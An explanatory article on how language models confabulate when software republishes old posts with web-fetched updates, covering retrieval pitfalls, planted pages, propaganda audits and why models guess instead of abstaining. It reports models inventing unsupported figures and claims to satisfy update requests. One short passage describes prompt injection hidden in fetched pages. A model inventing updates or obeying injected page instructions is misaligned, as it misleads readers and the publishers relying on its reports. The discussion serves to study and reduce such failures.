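# Language-model confabulation when old posts are republished with machine-fetched updates

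## What a machine update of an old post involves

A machine update is an addition or change that a language model makes to an old post to reflect later events. A language model is a program that writes by predicting one word after another, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The old post is something a person wrote, such as a news article, blog entry, forum post or encyclopedia entry, that a publisher wants to republish. Software usually searches the web for what has happened since, gives the model the pages it finds, and puts the model's text into the post. The updated post may then be published under the name of someone who never saw the new sentences.

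### Why old posts go stale and come back

Posts become outdated as prices, staff and software change. The marketing analyst Christopher Penn describes one of his own in *How to Update Old Content With AI* (2025), an issue of his newsletter Almost Timely News. His 2017 post on predictive analytics for social media still drew 480 visits in 2025. By then Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, one of the tools involved, and most of the field had moved from the programming language R to Python. Penn judged the outdated post "more harmful than helpful".

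He wanted to repair it because people were still reading it, which is the usual motive. Reviving a page that once ranked well in search engines is easier than establishing a new one. The crudest way to revive a page is to change only the date. RevivePress, a plugin described on fair.pm's *RevivePress* page, resets the publication date to today, which moves the post back to the front page and into the site's feeds. Its makers reason that people like to share new content and judge newness by the date. Readers may also take the new date to mean that someone has reviewed the text, although a plugin of this kind republishes it without review.

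Penn reports seeing at least a dozen sessions on tuning up old content with AI at recent marketing conferences. Almost all of them relied only on what the model had learned in training. That cannot work for news, because a model has no record of events after its training ended. The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system retrieves documents for the task and the model writes from them as well as from its training. A fetched page is a web page that the system retrieves as evidence for an update.

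### An invented example

The charity, the people and the trial in this 2019 blog post are all fictional.

> The Pellam Lamp Fund, which Miriam Tolland directs, gives solar reading lamps to schoolchildren. As of 2019 it has 14 staff. A randomised trial (link) found that children with lamps read for longer in the evening. I think the Fund will probably be working in a second country by 2024.

Suppose Jonas Feld replaced Tolland in 2023, the staff has since shrunk to nine, and an out-of-date charity directory still lists 20. A publisher wants to republish the post in December 2026.

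### From claims to publication

Unstale, a plugin for the website software WordPress, runs this kind of process on already published posts. Its developer, Web & SEO Ltd, keeps a long public listing and changelog, which describe what the plugin is meant to do and some of the bugs the developer has fixed.

The first step is to split the post into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. The first sentence about the Fund contains two, one about Tolland and one about lamps. The last sentence is harder to split because it hedges a forecast with "I think" and "probably". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that claim extraction has to keep "X is true" apart from "X is likely true". If the splitter drops the hedges, later steps will treat the forecast as a statement of fact and try to correct it.

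Checking every claim costs money, so the system picks those that may have gone out of date. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), a handbook chapter on how programs can reason about a changing world, gives e^(−λΔ) as a standard expression for the probability that a fact still holds a time Δ after someone last observed it, where λ is the rate at which facts of that kind lapse. As a made-up example, suppose that directors of small charities leave once every eight years on average, and that staff numbers change once every two years. After seven years, the chance that Tolland has stayed on is e^(−0.875), about 42%, and the chance that the staff number has never moved from 14 is e^(−3.5), about 3%. A trial's findings about its own participants hardly lapse at all, though the link to them may be dead.

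Unstale's developer promised in September 2026 that the plugin checks "every figure and price" in a post. In a later version of the listing, which the Taiwanese site mxp.tw (2026) reproduces, the promise is to check the "most important claims". That is probably more realistic, and it means that some claims go unchecked. Years need particular judgement, because "best laptops 2025" ought to become "best laptops 2026", while the year of a study, a law or a statistic ought to stay. The plugin leaves that distinction to the model, with an instruction to keep the original year if in doubt. If the model follows the instruction, it should leave "As of 2019 it has 14 staff" unchanged.

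The next step is a live search, which retrieves what web pages state today, whether or not it is true. One of those pages gives the Fund 20 staff. The developer of Unstale therefore overstates what a search can do in saying that it bases the rewrite on "what is true today". Site owners also cannot easily see how many searches a rewrite involved, because the add-ons that connect WordPress to the AI companies do not report the number to the plugin's log.

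A person or program then has to choose among the results. For the Fund, these might be its own staff page, the old directory entry and a news story about a different lamp charity. If none of them is reliable, the system should abstain, which means reporting that it found nothing reliable and leaving the claim unchanged. According to its developer, Unstale does this by noting in the log that a step could not verify a claim, "instead of inventing one". This describes the intended behavior, and the listing gives no figure for how often the model does so.

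In the writing step, the model receives the old post, the evidence and a set of instructions. Unstale's lightest level, Minimal, covers typos, facts, internal links and the date. The next level, Balanced, also works on readability, adds boxes of key takeaways and rewrites the title and description that search engines display. Some errors in this step had little to do with facts. Before version 1.9.0, the plugin could switch an article from informal to formal address because the model wasn't told which form the author had used. Before version 1.14.3, a site that updated the plugin during a long rewrite could publish a post with one passage duplicated and another missing.

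A fact-check should follow the rewrite, but until version 1.10.0 Unstale checked only the original article. Any price or percentage that the model introduced reached the review screen unchecked, below a count of checked facts that, the developer concedes, looked like approval of the whole proposal. The plugin now searches the web for each passage with a figure that the original lacked, and lists the figures that are outdated or that no source confirms. This is an improvement, but a passage whose only change is a new director's name would still go unchecked. The developer also exempts sentences whose only new number is the current year, so the check would miss a wrong change from "As of 2019 it has 14 staff" to "As of 2026 it has 14 staff".

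Publication is the last step. By default, Unstale puts each proposal in a queue, where the site owner sees the current and proposed posts side by side with the differences marked (a diff), and approves or discards the proposal. An optional automatic mode skips the approval. The plugin then republishes the post with a new date, and the owner can restore the earlier version. Some research systems give the reviewer more than a diff. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) presents one that also lists the claims the new text would add.

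The developer estimates that updating a 1,000-word article at the Balanced level costs between $0.08 and $0.73, depending on the model, and says that actual runs on the cheapest model cost about two cents. At the estimated prices, updating an archive of 400 such posts would cost between $32 and $292. Reading 400 diffs with any care would take a person days, so review is the step a busy publisher has most reason to skimp on.

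### Notes, edits and rewrites

The new text can reach the reader in three forms. The first is a dated note beside the unchanged original, such as "Update, December 2026: the Fund's website now names Jonas Feld as director and lists nine staff." Any error is confined to the note, and the reader can see who wrote each part and when.

Edits inside the post read more smoothly but are riskier. If an edit replaces Tolland's name with Feld's and leaves the next sentence unchanged, the post wrongly implies that Feld ran a staff of 14 in 2019, even though each sentence is defensible on its own.

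In a full rewrite, the model generates the whole post again, including sentences that didn't need to change. The author's "I think" may become "experts expected" or disappear. Unstale's Minimal level is meant to make edits within the existing text. Balanced also works on readability, which brings it somewhat closer to a full rewrite.

### New knowledge and a changed world

If a fetched page names Feld as director, what should happen to the old sentence depends on whether the world has changed or only what people know about it. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon drew this distinction for databases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter of Peter Gärdenfors's collection *Belief Revision*. They called it "update" when the world described has changed and "revision" when new information arrives about an unchanged world. Because a machine update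 can do either, Keller and Winslett's older terms, "change-recording" and "knowledge-adding", cause less confusion. *On Expansion and Contraction of DL-Lite Knowledge Bases* (2020) recounts these older terms.

The difference affects what one may conclude from the same information. *Reasoning About Action and Change* illustrates this with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. Someone learns that it holds no banana. If nobody has disturbed the basket, it must hold the apple. But if somebody has just taken out any banana that was there, the basket holds an apple or nothing.

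Feld's appointment as the Fund's director in 2023 is a change to record, and the 2019 sentence is still right about 2019. If the page had shown that Feld was already director in 2019, the post would have been wrong from the start and its author would owe readers a correction. A reanalysis that found a miscount in the trial would also be new knowledge, because how much those children read in the past cannot change. A model given only a mismatch between an old sentence and a new page cannot tell whether the sentence is outdated or was always wrong unless the page gives dates, and many pages give none.

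The forecast fits neither case well. It records what the author thought in 2019, and no later event can make that record false. An update may add whether the Fund reached a second country by 2024, but it should not change the forecast itself.

### Confabulation, faithfulness and factual accuracy

Confabulation is fluent, specific content that a model produces without support. The word comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false recollections they believe. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its 2024 profile of generative AI risks as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and also counts output that diverges from the material the model received. "Hallucination" is the more common word for much the same thing, though some commenters on NIST's draft objected that it attributes human characteristics to software.

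Faithfulness and factual accuracy are different standards. A text is faithful if it says only what its given sources support, and factually accurate if it is true of the world, whatever its sources say. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark the answer wrong because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general questions might mark it right.

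A machine update can be unfaithful to its sources without being false, or false without being unfaithful. "The Fund now has 20 staff" is faithful to the directory page but false. "Tolland left in 2023" is true, but it is unfaithful if no fetched page mentions her departure and the model guessed.

Models do sometimes add true facts that their source does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a news article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. One model's summary correctly added "2016", as the journalist's own summary had. The same sentence also named a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept correct additions that improve a summary, but their annotators found that over 90% of the additions from outside the article were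 wrong. Those systems were far weaker than today's, so the percentage is out of date, but readers still have the same difficulty because "2016" and "Goldwin" look equally reliable in the summary.

Liu and colleagues make such disagreements explicit by asking evaluators to choose in advance which reference determines what is true, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The claim "20 staff" is true if the fetched pages are the reference and the directory is the only page fetched, but false if the reference is the actual state of the Fund. If the old post is the reference, even the correct sentence "Jonas Feld directs the Fund" contradicts it.

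Their definition of hallucination excludes claims that no source confirms or denies. If the model adds such a claim about the Fund's plans for an office in Leeds, it is not a hallucination by their definition. It is still an unsupported claim, meaning an atomic claim that the cited or supplied sources contradict or do not contain, and a publisher who prints it has printed a confabulation.

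## What the search step brings back and why it is hard to trust

An update that faithfully reports what its fetched pages say also repeats their mistakes, so much of its accuracy depends on which pages the software finds and can open.

### From an old claim to a set of pages

The software usually has a model turn each selected claim into one or more search queries. For the claim that Miriam Tolland directs the Fund, the query might be "Pellam Lamp Fund director". Small differences in wording can change the results. "Miriam Tolland Pellam Lamp Fund" will mostly find pages from her years there, and may miss the announcement of Jonas Feld's appointment if it doesn't mention her. "Miriam Tolland resigns" assumes that she resigned, and the search will return whatever best matches that guess, perhaps the resignation of some other Tolland.

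The search engine then scores the pages in its index, typically by combining how many of the query's words a page contains, how closely its meaning matches the query, how many other sites link to it and how recent it appears to be. The software opens a few of the highest-scoring pages, cuts them into passages and gives the model the passages that best match the claim. None of these steps checks whether a page is accurate, so a directory entry headed "Pellam Lamp Fund: staff" can easily outrank an annual report with the correct number on page 30.

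*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four chatbots run in April 2025, provides some evidence on how query wording affects results. The researchers asked about false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. The chatbots cited Pravda pages in 34 of 416 answers, almost always when the question was narrow and closely matched a Pravda story. The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever exists. Most facts about a small charity are probably in a data void too, though usually nobody is trying to exploit it.

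### Namesakes, dates and copies

A search for Jonas Feld may find a dentist of the same name. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) lists ambiguous names, outdated documents and false information among the causes of conflicting evidence. A model that receives pages about both people may merge them into one biography.

Confusing two people who share a name can do harm when one of them has a criminal record. The South Florida Standard presented itself as a local news site, but its reporters were AI-generated. According to WLRN (2026), a Florida public broadcaster, two of them shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026) traces the site to a man who helped people convicted of white-collar crimes repair their reputations online. The site's administrator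 says the names were random. Either way, a system updating an old post about one of those cases could find the fake reporter's biography and add that the defendant now works in journalism. Before using a page about a person, the software should require a second matching detail, such as an employer or a town.

Dates cause a similar problem. If the directory entry has no date, the model can't determine whether the Fund had 20 staff before or after it had 14. A visible date may also mislead, since a plugin like RevivePress can make a 2018 entry look like the newest evidence. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of the web pages that AI answers cite, rightly scores freshness separately from factual accuracy. A date attached to the claim, as in "nine staff as of March 2026", is much better evidence than a date at the top of the page.

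Pages that copy each other can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a page is three times as likely to list 20 staff if that is the true number as if it isn't, and the odds start out even. Three pages that checked independently would raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If two of the pages copied the third, the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75%. Copying can happen on a large scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites in the Pravda network. The sites produced no original content and gathered material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Software can catch some copies by looking for shared wording or a shared unusual mistake, but paraphrases are harder to spot.

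### Dead links and changed pages

The old post's own links are a promising place to look because the author chose them, but many no longer work. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled almost a million web pages from 2013 to 2023 and tested whether they still opened in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and about a fifth of those from 2021. These figures are conservative, because Pew counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine definite error codes. Dead links were also widely spread across English Wikipedia, where only 11% of references were dead but 54% of pages had at least one.

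Software can detect a dead link from the error it produces, but a page whose content has changed looks normal. In *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (CJR, 2021), John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain measured both problems in New York Times articles. They found that 25% of links to specific pages on other sites were dead, rising to 43% for links from 2008. Reviewers then opened 4,500 of the working links and found that 13% no longer led to the information the article had referred to. For articles from 2009, the share was 25%. Combining the 2008 and 2009 figures gives a rough estimate that 57% of links from that period had either died or lost their relevant content.

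Estimates from academic writing are higher. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2016 study in which over 75% of cited web pages had changed since their citation and a study of theses in which about half had. These estimates are probably higher partly because they count changed pages, and a page can change but still contain the fact it was cited for.

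One of the New York Times examples shows how a changed page could lead to a false update. A 2008 article named a member of the New York City Council and linked to his page on the council's site. The same address now leads to the page of the district's current member. A model comparing the article with the page might treat the name as the newspaper's error, when the article is just older and someone else now holds the seat.

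A whole site can change hands too. WORLD's *Chatbot news network* describes washingtonindependent.com, which hosted a news site until at least 2014. That site shut down, and the address later led to a new "Washington Independent" that appeared to be AI-written. An old post that cites the original would lend credibility to the replacement.

An archived copy solves part of the problem because it shows what the author probably saw. An update may need both this copy and the live page, which shows what is there now. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is the best-known collection of such copies. Internet Archive staff looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's data for *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026). About 26% were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of most of those, so 10% of all the addresses had neither a live page nor a copy there. For general web pages from 2013, it had copies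 of only about 38% of the dead ones.

News organizations are now restricting this fallback. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive* (Lozo, 2026) reports that the outlets want to keep their articles out of AI training. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cites a count of 241 news sites, and a later headline gives 340 for local outlets alone (*340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*).

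### Sites that turn AI crawlers away

Many publishers also try to keep out the AI companies' own crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they want to exclude and the pages those crawlers should not visit, though compliance is voluntary.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites had done so.

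In their sample, misinformation sites make up 13% of the sites with a valid file, but 26% of those that block no AI crawler completely. The 26% figure is close to a worst case, because each crawler is blocked by only some of the sites that block any. Many of the crawlers also collect text for training, and blocking those matters less to an update than blocking live retrieval. But by May 2025 about 45% of reputable sites also blocked ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages when a user's request calls for them.

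The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is less clear when sites block crawlers directly instead of relying on them to obey robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About a quarter of the sites in each group refused ClaudeBot, while 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused Anthropic-AI. So crawlers that respect robots.txt are at the clearest disadvantage. The study didn't measure whether AI answers got worse as a result, and a search engine's crawler may still have access to a site that bars the AI companies.

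If the local newspaper that reported Feld's appointment blocks the software, the next result may be an aggregator's garbled summary. The log should then record that the software could not open the newspaper's page. Otherwise a reviewer may think no better source exists.

### AI-written pages and circular sourcing

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, named five people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted as EFF experts in the previous two months. None of them exists. EFF tried to reach the site's listed contacts but got no reply. On June 9 the site then published quotes from "Jared Cohen", an EFF executive director it had also invented.

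EFF suspects AI but doesn't show that a model wrote the articles. Whether one did makes little difference to an update. Suppose an old post names EFF's director and a search returns the June 9 story. The story is recent and relevant, and gives a full name and job title. An update that replaced the real director with Cohen would match its source and still be wrong. The software could find the mistake by checking EFF's staff page, but only if it opened that page.

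Signs that once suggested a real newsroom are now cheap to produce. PetaPixel reports that a $10 domain name and a text prompt are enough to make a local news site with a mission statement, a masthead, and reporters with biographies and email addresses. A system that checks for an author's name and a contact page will accept such a site.

Machine-fetched updates can add to the bad pages that later searches find. Suppose a publisher approves the incorrect sentence "The Fund now has 20 staff" for an old blog post. The post now has a December 2026 date, a human author's name and the links it has collected since 2019. The next system to check the number will find it on two pages, the directory and the blog. If the directory's owner also uses a model to refresh its entries, the model may keep the error because the blog repeats it. Each page then supports the other, although neither has any evidence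 for the number.

Researchers have seen parts of this happen with propaganda. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda pages cited as sources on Wikipedia, which makes them look as if an editor had checked them. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes false stories that spread across fringe sites until AI summaries repeat and reinforce them. To stop this loop, software has to trace a number back to whoever first published it. Publishers can help by labeling machine updates so that other systems can avoid counting them as independent evidence.

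### Planted pages

Anyone with a website can exploit these weaknesses. In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his own site that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he recounts in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. During the interview his host searched for another list he had invented, of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and Google's AI summary repeated that too.

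Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to displace him with a page about a later contest, and failed. Germain guesses that his claim had an advantage because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make an AI tool more likely to repeat it. These anecdotes involve subjects on which no honest page existed, so they don't show how often planting a false claim works. But there may be almost no honest pages about a small charity's staff numbers either.

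There is more evidence on propaganda, although the audits measure different things. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes that study for not publishing all its prompts, for using prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. Its own audit found that 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but about a third of the other answers that cited the network treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

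The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found a higher rate when it counted references to Russian state-controlled outlets (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Nearly one in five answers to questions about the war in Ukraine contained such a reference, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Some of these references may have been reasonable, since a state outlet is a fair source for what its government says.

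A more recent audit by the British think tank Demos used 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under US and EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers from five models treated the group's claims as legitimate or endorsed them. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and about 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only through OpenAI's developer interface, not through ChatGPT. This should reassure publishers less than it reassures ordinary users, because update plugins typically reach models through developer interfaces too.

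All these audits started from known falsehoods or a contested war, so their percentages don't apply to an average old post. The audits are most relevant to old posts about politics, health or products, where somebody gains from changing the answer.

A fetched page can also contain instructions aimed at the model, sometimes hidden from human visitors. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Models don't reliably distinguish these instructions from the ones they are supposed to follow, so a model that has read outside pages should be able to propose an update but not publish it.

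### Deciding between two pages that disagree

Suppose the Fund's staff page lists nine people and the directory lists 20. The software should first check that both pages describe the same organization on the same date, and that neither is a copy of the other. If they still disagree, it should prefer the source in a better position to know. The Fund can count its own staff, so the software should use the Fund's page. But the Fund has an interest in saying that its lamps help children to read, so the report of the trial is a better source for that claim. If no page is clearly better, the software can leave the old sentence alone or withhold the disputed claim.

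A ready-made list of reliable sites won't settle many such cases. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports that Media Bias/Fact Check covers around 8,000 domains, and it excludes domains without a factuality rating from its own credibility scores. A small charity's website is unlikely to have a rating.

Asking a model to rate the site can also mislead, because the model may mark down a site it doesn't know. In one example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 rated a site low in credibility because it could find no information about it. Media Bias/Fact Check also rated that site low, so the answer was right, but the same reasoning would count against the Fund's own page.

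Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting sources when their training data doesn't cover the subject. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, organization or other entity, identical except for one fact, and asked which version was correct. They then attributed the tables to different kinds of sources and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Most models favored government bodies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users.

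Repetition reversed this order. When two social media users gave the same answer in separate tables, every model preferred their answer to the government source's, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice added no evidence but still produced a shift of 30 points. When the researchers instead put both users' names on a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's answer. This suggests that update software should merge matching claims before passing them to the model. An instruction to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order.

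When the models were given the option "Can't be answered" and no information about the sources, most assigned that option a probability under 10%, though Qwen2.5 32B assigned it 59%. The tests allowed no step-by-step reasoning and used older, mostly small models, so current systems may do better.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports a related weakness in newer models. The study placed four sources in a workplace chat, one of which disagreed with the rest. In one scenario, the dissenter supported an estimate of customer retention with a margin of error impossibly small for a sample of 2,400. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time when it reviewed that claim alone. But in the group chats, it gave impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones (0.67 and 0.68, on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter).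 Models sometimes called the number suspicious in their reasoning and relied on it anyway.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for, although in practice nobody knows in advance which error to name. They conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because the models that gave less weight to false statistics also gave less to valid ones. That seems too harsh on GPT-5.4, whose weight on impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26 while its weight on valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Other models did worse, and two gave impossible statistics more weight with the checklist than without it.

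Asking a model in general terms to consider reliability may achieve even less. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy its retrieved documents were and then rewrote its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

Checking each page separately before combining them looks more promising, since the models in Pradhan and Goley's study flagged far more problems when given one claim at a time. But under the same review prompt they also criticized every valid claim, so software that discarded every page a model criticized would have no sources left.

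## Why a model invents an update when evidence is missing

A model told to write an update will often produce a new figure even when the search finds no usable source. This happens partly because of how developers train and grade models, and partly because of the request itself.

### Plausible text and true text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. A number is likely to follow "The Fund now has", and "staff" to follow the number. The model can learn this pattern from thousands of charity pages, but it can learn the right number only from pages that give it, and for a small charity there may be one such page or none.

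In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season.

Their explanation starts from a task that is easier than writing. Mix true statements from real text with an equal number of plausible false ones, and label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can do this if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which labels badly must also write badly:

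error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labeling − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output that passes the 1/E test and the share of real text that passes it.

The proof treats the two kinds of labeling mistake separately. If the labeler accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E. The statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the labeling test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the labeler rejects true statements, the model gives each of them a probability of 1/E or less, so together they make up at most V/E of its output. But a calibrated model produces low-probability statements as often as real text contains them, so false statements must make up the rest of its low-probability output.

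The Fund's staff number shows how close the bound can be to the real error rate. Suppose every number from 1 to 50 looks equally plausible, only one is right, and the model always gives a number. Each number gets a probability of 2%, just below the threshold of 1/49, so the labeler rejects them all. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so its error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a writing error rate of at least 1 − 1/49, or about 98%. The real rate is also 98%, because 49 of the 50 answers are wrong.

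Training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

### Facts that appear once

The paper's best-known result is about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

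The reasoning uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many people's birthdays appear only once in the text, many other people's birthdays probably don't appear at all. A model that imitates the text will still give birthdays for those people, but it can only guess them.

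The full bound subtracts several corrections from the share of one-off facts, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and about half a point for a billion, so the bound is weak for small collections of text.

The rarity of a fact doesn't explain every invention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up in Nature, lists town meeting notes and obituaries as likely places for one-off facts. Models should be less likely to invent books and articles, because websites, CVs and other publications mention real ones repeatedly, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. An update that adds a citation therefore needs checking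 even when the subject is well known.

### Why guessing pays

The bound applies to models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Developers then train them further, partly to make them admit what they don't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages such admissions. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help.

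Suppose the model can narrow down the Fund's staff number, since the old post gives 14 and small charities rarely grow to 50. Its best guess is 12, with a 20% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8L, while abstaining always scores zero.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Chance of being right at which guessing breaks even |
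|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

In general, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). A publisher who would rather leave nine posts outdated than print one invented number should want the model to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Most tests instead use the scoring in the top row. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

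The 2026 paper shows how this could discourage a developer from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. They then tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Their reported scores imply that GPT-5 alone got 49% right and 44% wrong, and abstained on 7%. With the safeguard, it got 42% right and 14% wrong, and abstained on 44%. Errors also fell by about two thirds for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But all four models lost accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the safeguard. A publisher should probably accept it, although it won't catch an error when both attempts read the same wrong directory.

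When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more, but not enough. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points and the models had no safeguard, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. A publisher can put a similar rule in the instructions for an update, but shouldn't rely on the model to follow it well.

### Objections to the argument

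According to *Innovation* (2026), the basic bound in an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are. The newer bound holds up better as the training text grows, but it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely. For staff numbers, a guess near 14 is more likely to be right than a random one, so the bound overstates how often a model would be wrong about the Fund, though even a good guess is usually wrong.

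Researchers also disagree about whether invention is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of invention, which grading only makes worse. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes the more hopeful position stated in its title. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. This last point seems decisive for updates, since the software can always keep the old sentence.

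There is reasonably good evidence that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training several models with a reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but not that public leaderboards are the main reason today's models guess, because developers can choose their own training rewards whatever the leaderboards measure.

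Models sometimes invent claims that they can identify as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that models would commit to a wrong answer and then invent a claim to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of its mistakes. GPT-4 is now old, but an update could go wrong in the same way. Once the model has written that the Fund "has expanded", it may invent a larger staff number to match.

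### What a request for an update assumes

The instruction "Update this post" implies that there is something to update. People rarely post an "Update" to say that nothing has happened, so in training data, news nearly always follows that heading. A model that has found no news can still continue the pattern by inventing some.

A model is especially likely to invent an update for the staff number. At the turnover rate assumed earlier, there is only about a 3% chance that the number has stayed at 14 since 2019, so the sentence is probably outdated, but there is no evidence for any particular replacement. "The Fund now has 12 staff" combines a safe inference, that the number has changed, with an unsupported figure. An accurate update would give the search result: "The Fund had 14 staff in 2019; a search in December 2026 found no newer figure."

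That second sentence can look like a failure to whoever paid for the update. If a publisher judges the software by how many claims it refreshes, or an editor rejects every draft that contains no changes, either one recreates the top row of the table. The software needs a way to report "no change found" as a finished job, such as Unstale's log entry for a claim it couldn't verify.

Old posts are also full of small subjects, like the Fund, that the training text barely covers. The theory of one-off facts helps explain errors about the Fund's past, such as a wrong name for its first director. Its current staff count is a simpler problem, because the number may have changed after the model's training ended.

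### When the pages are relevant but don't answer the question

An instruction to abstain can work well when the model has nothing to read. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that such an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o from inventing answers when it was given no evidence. Update software usually supplies some evidence, which can make the model less likely to abstain.

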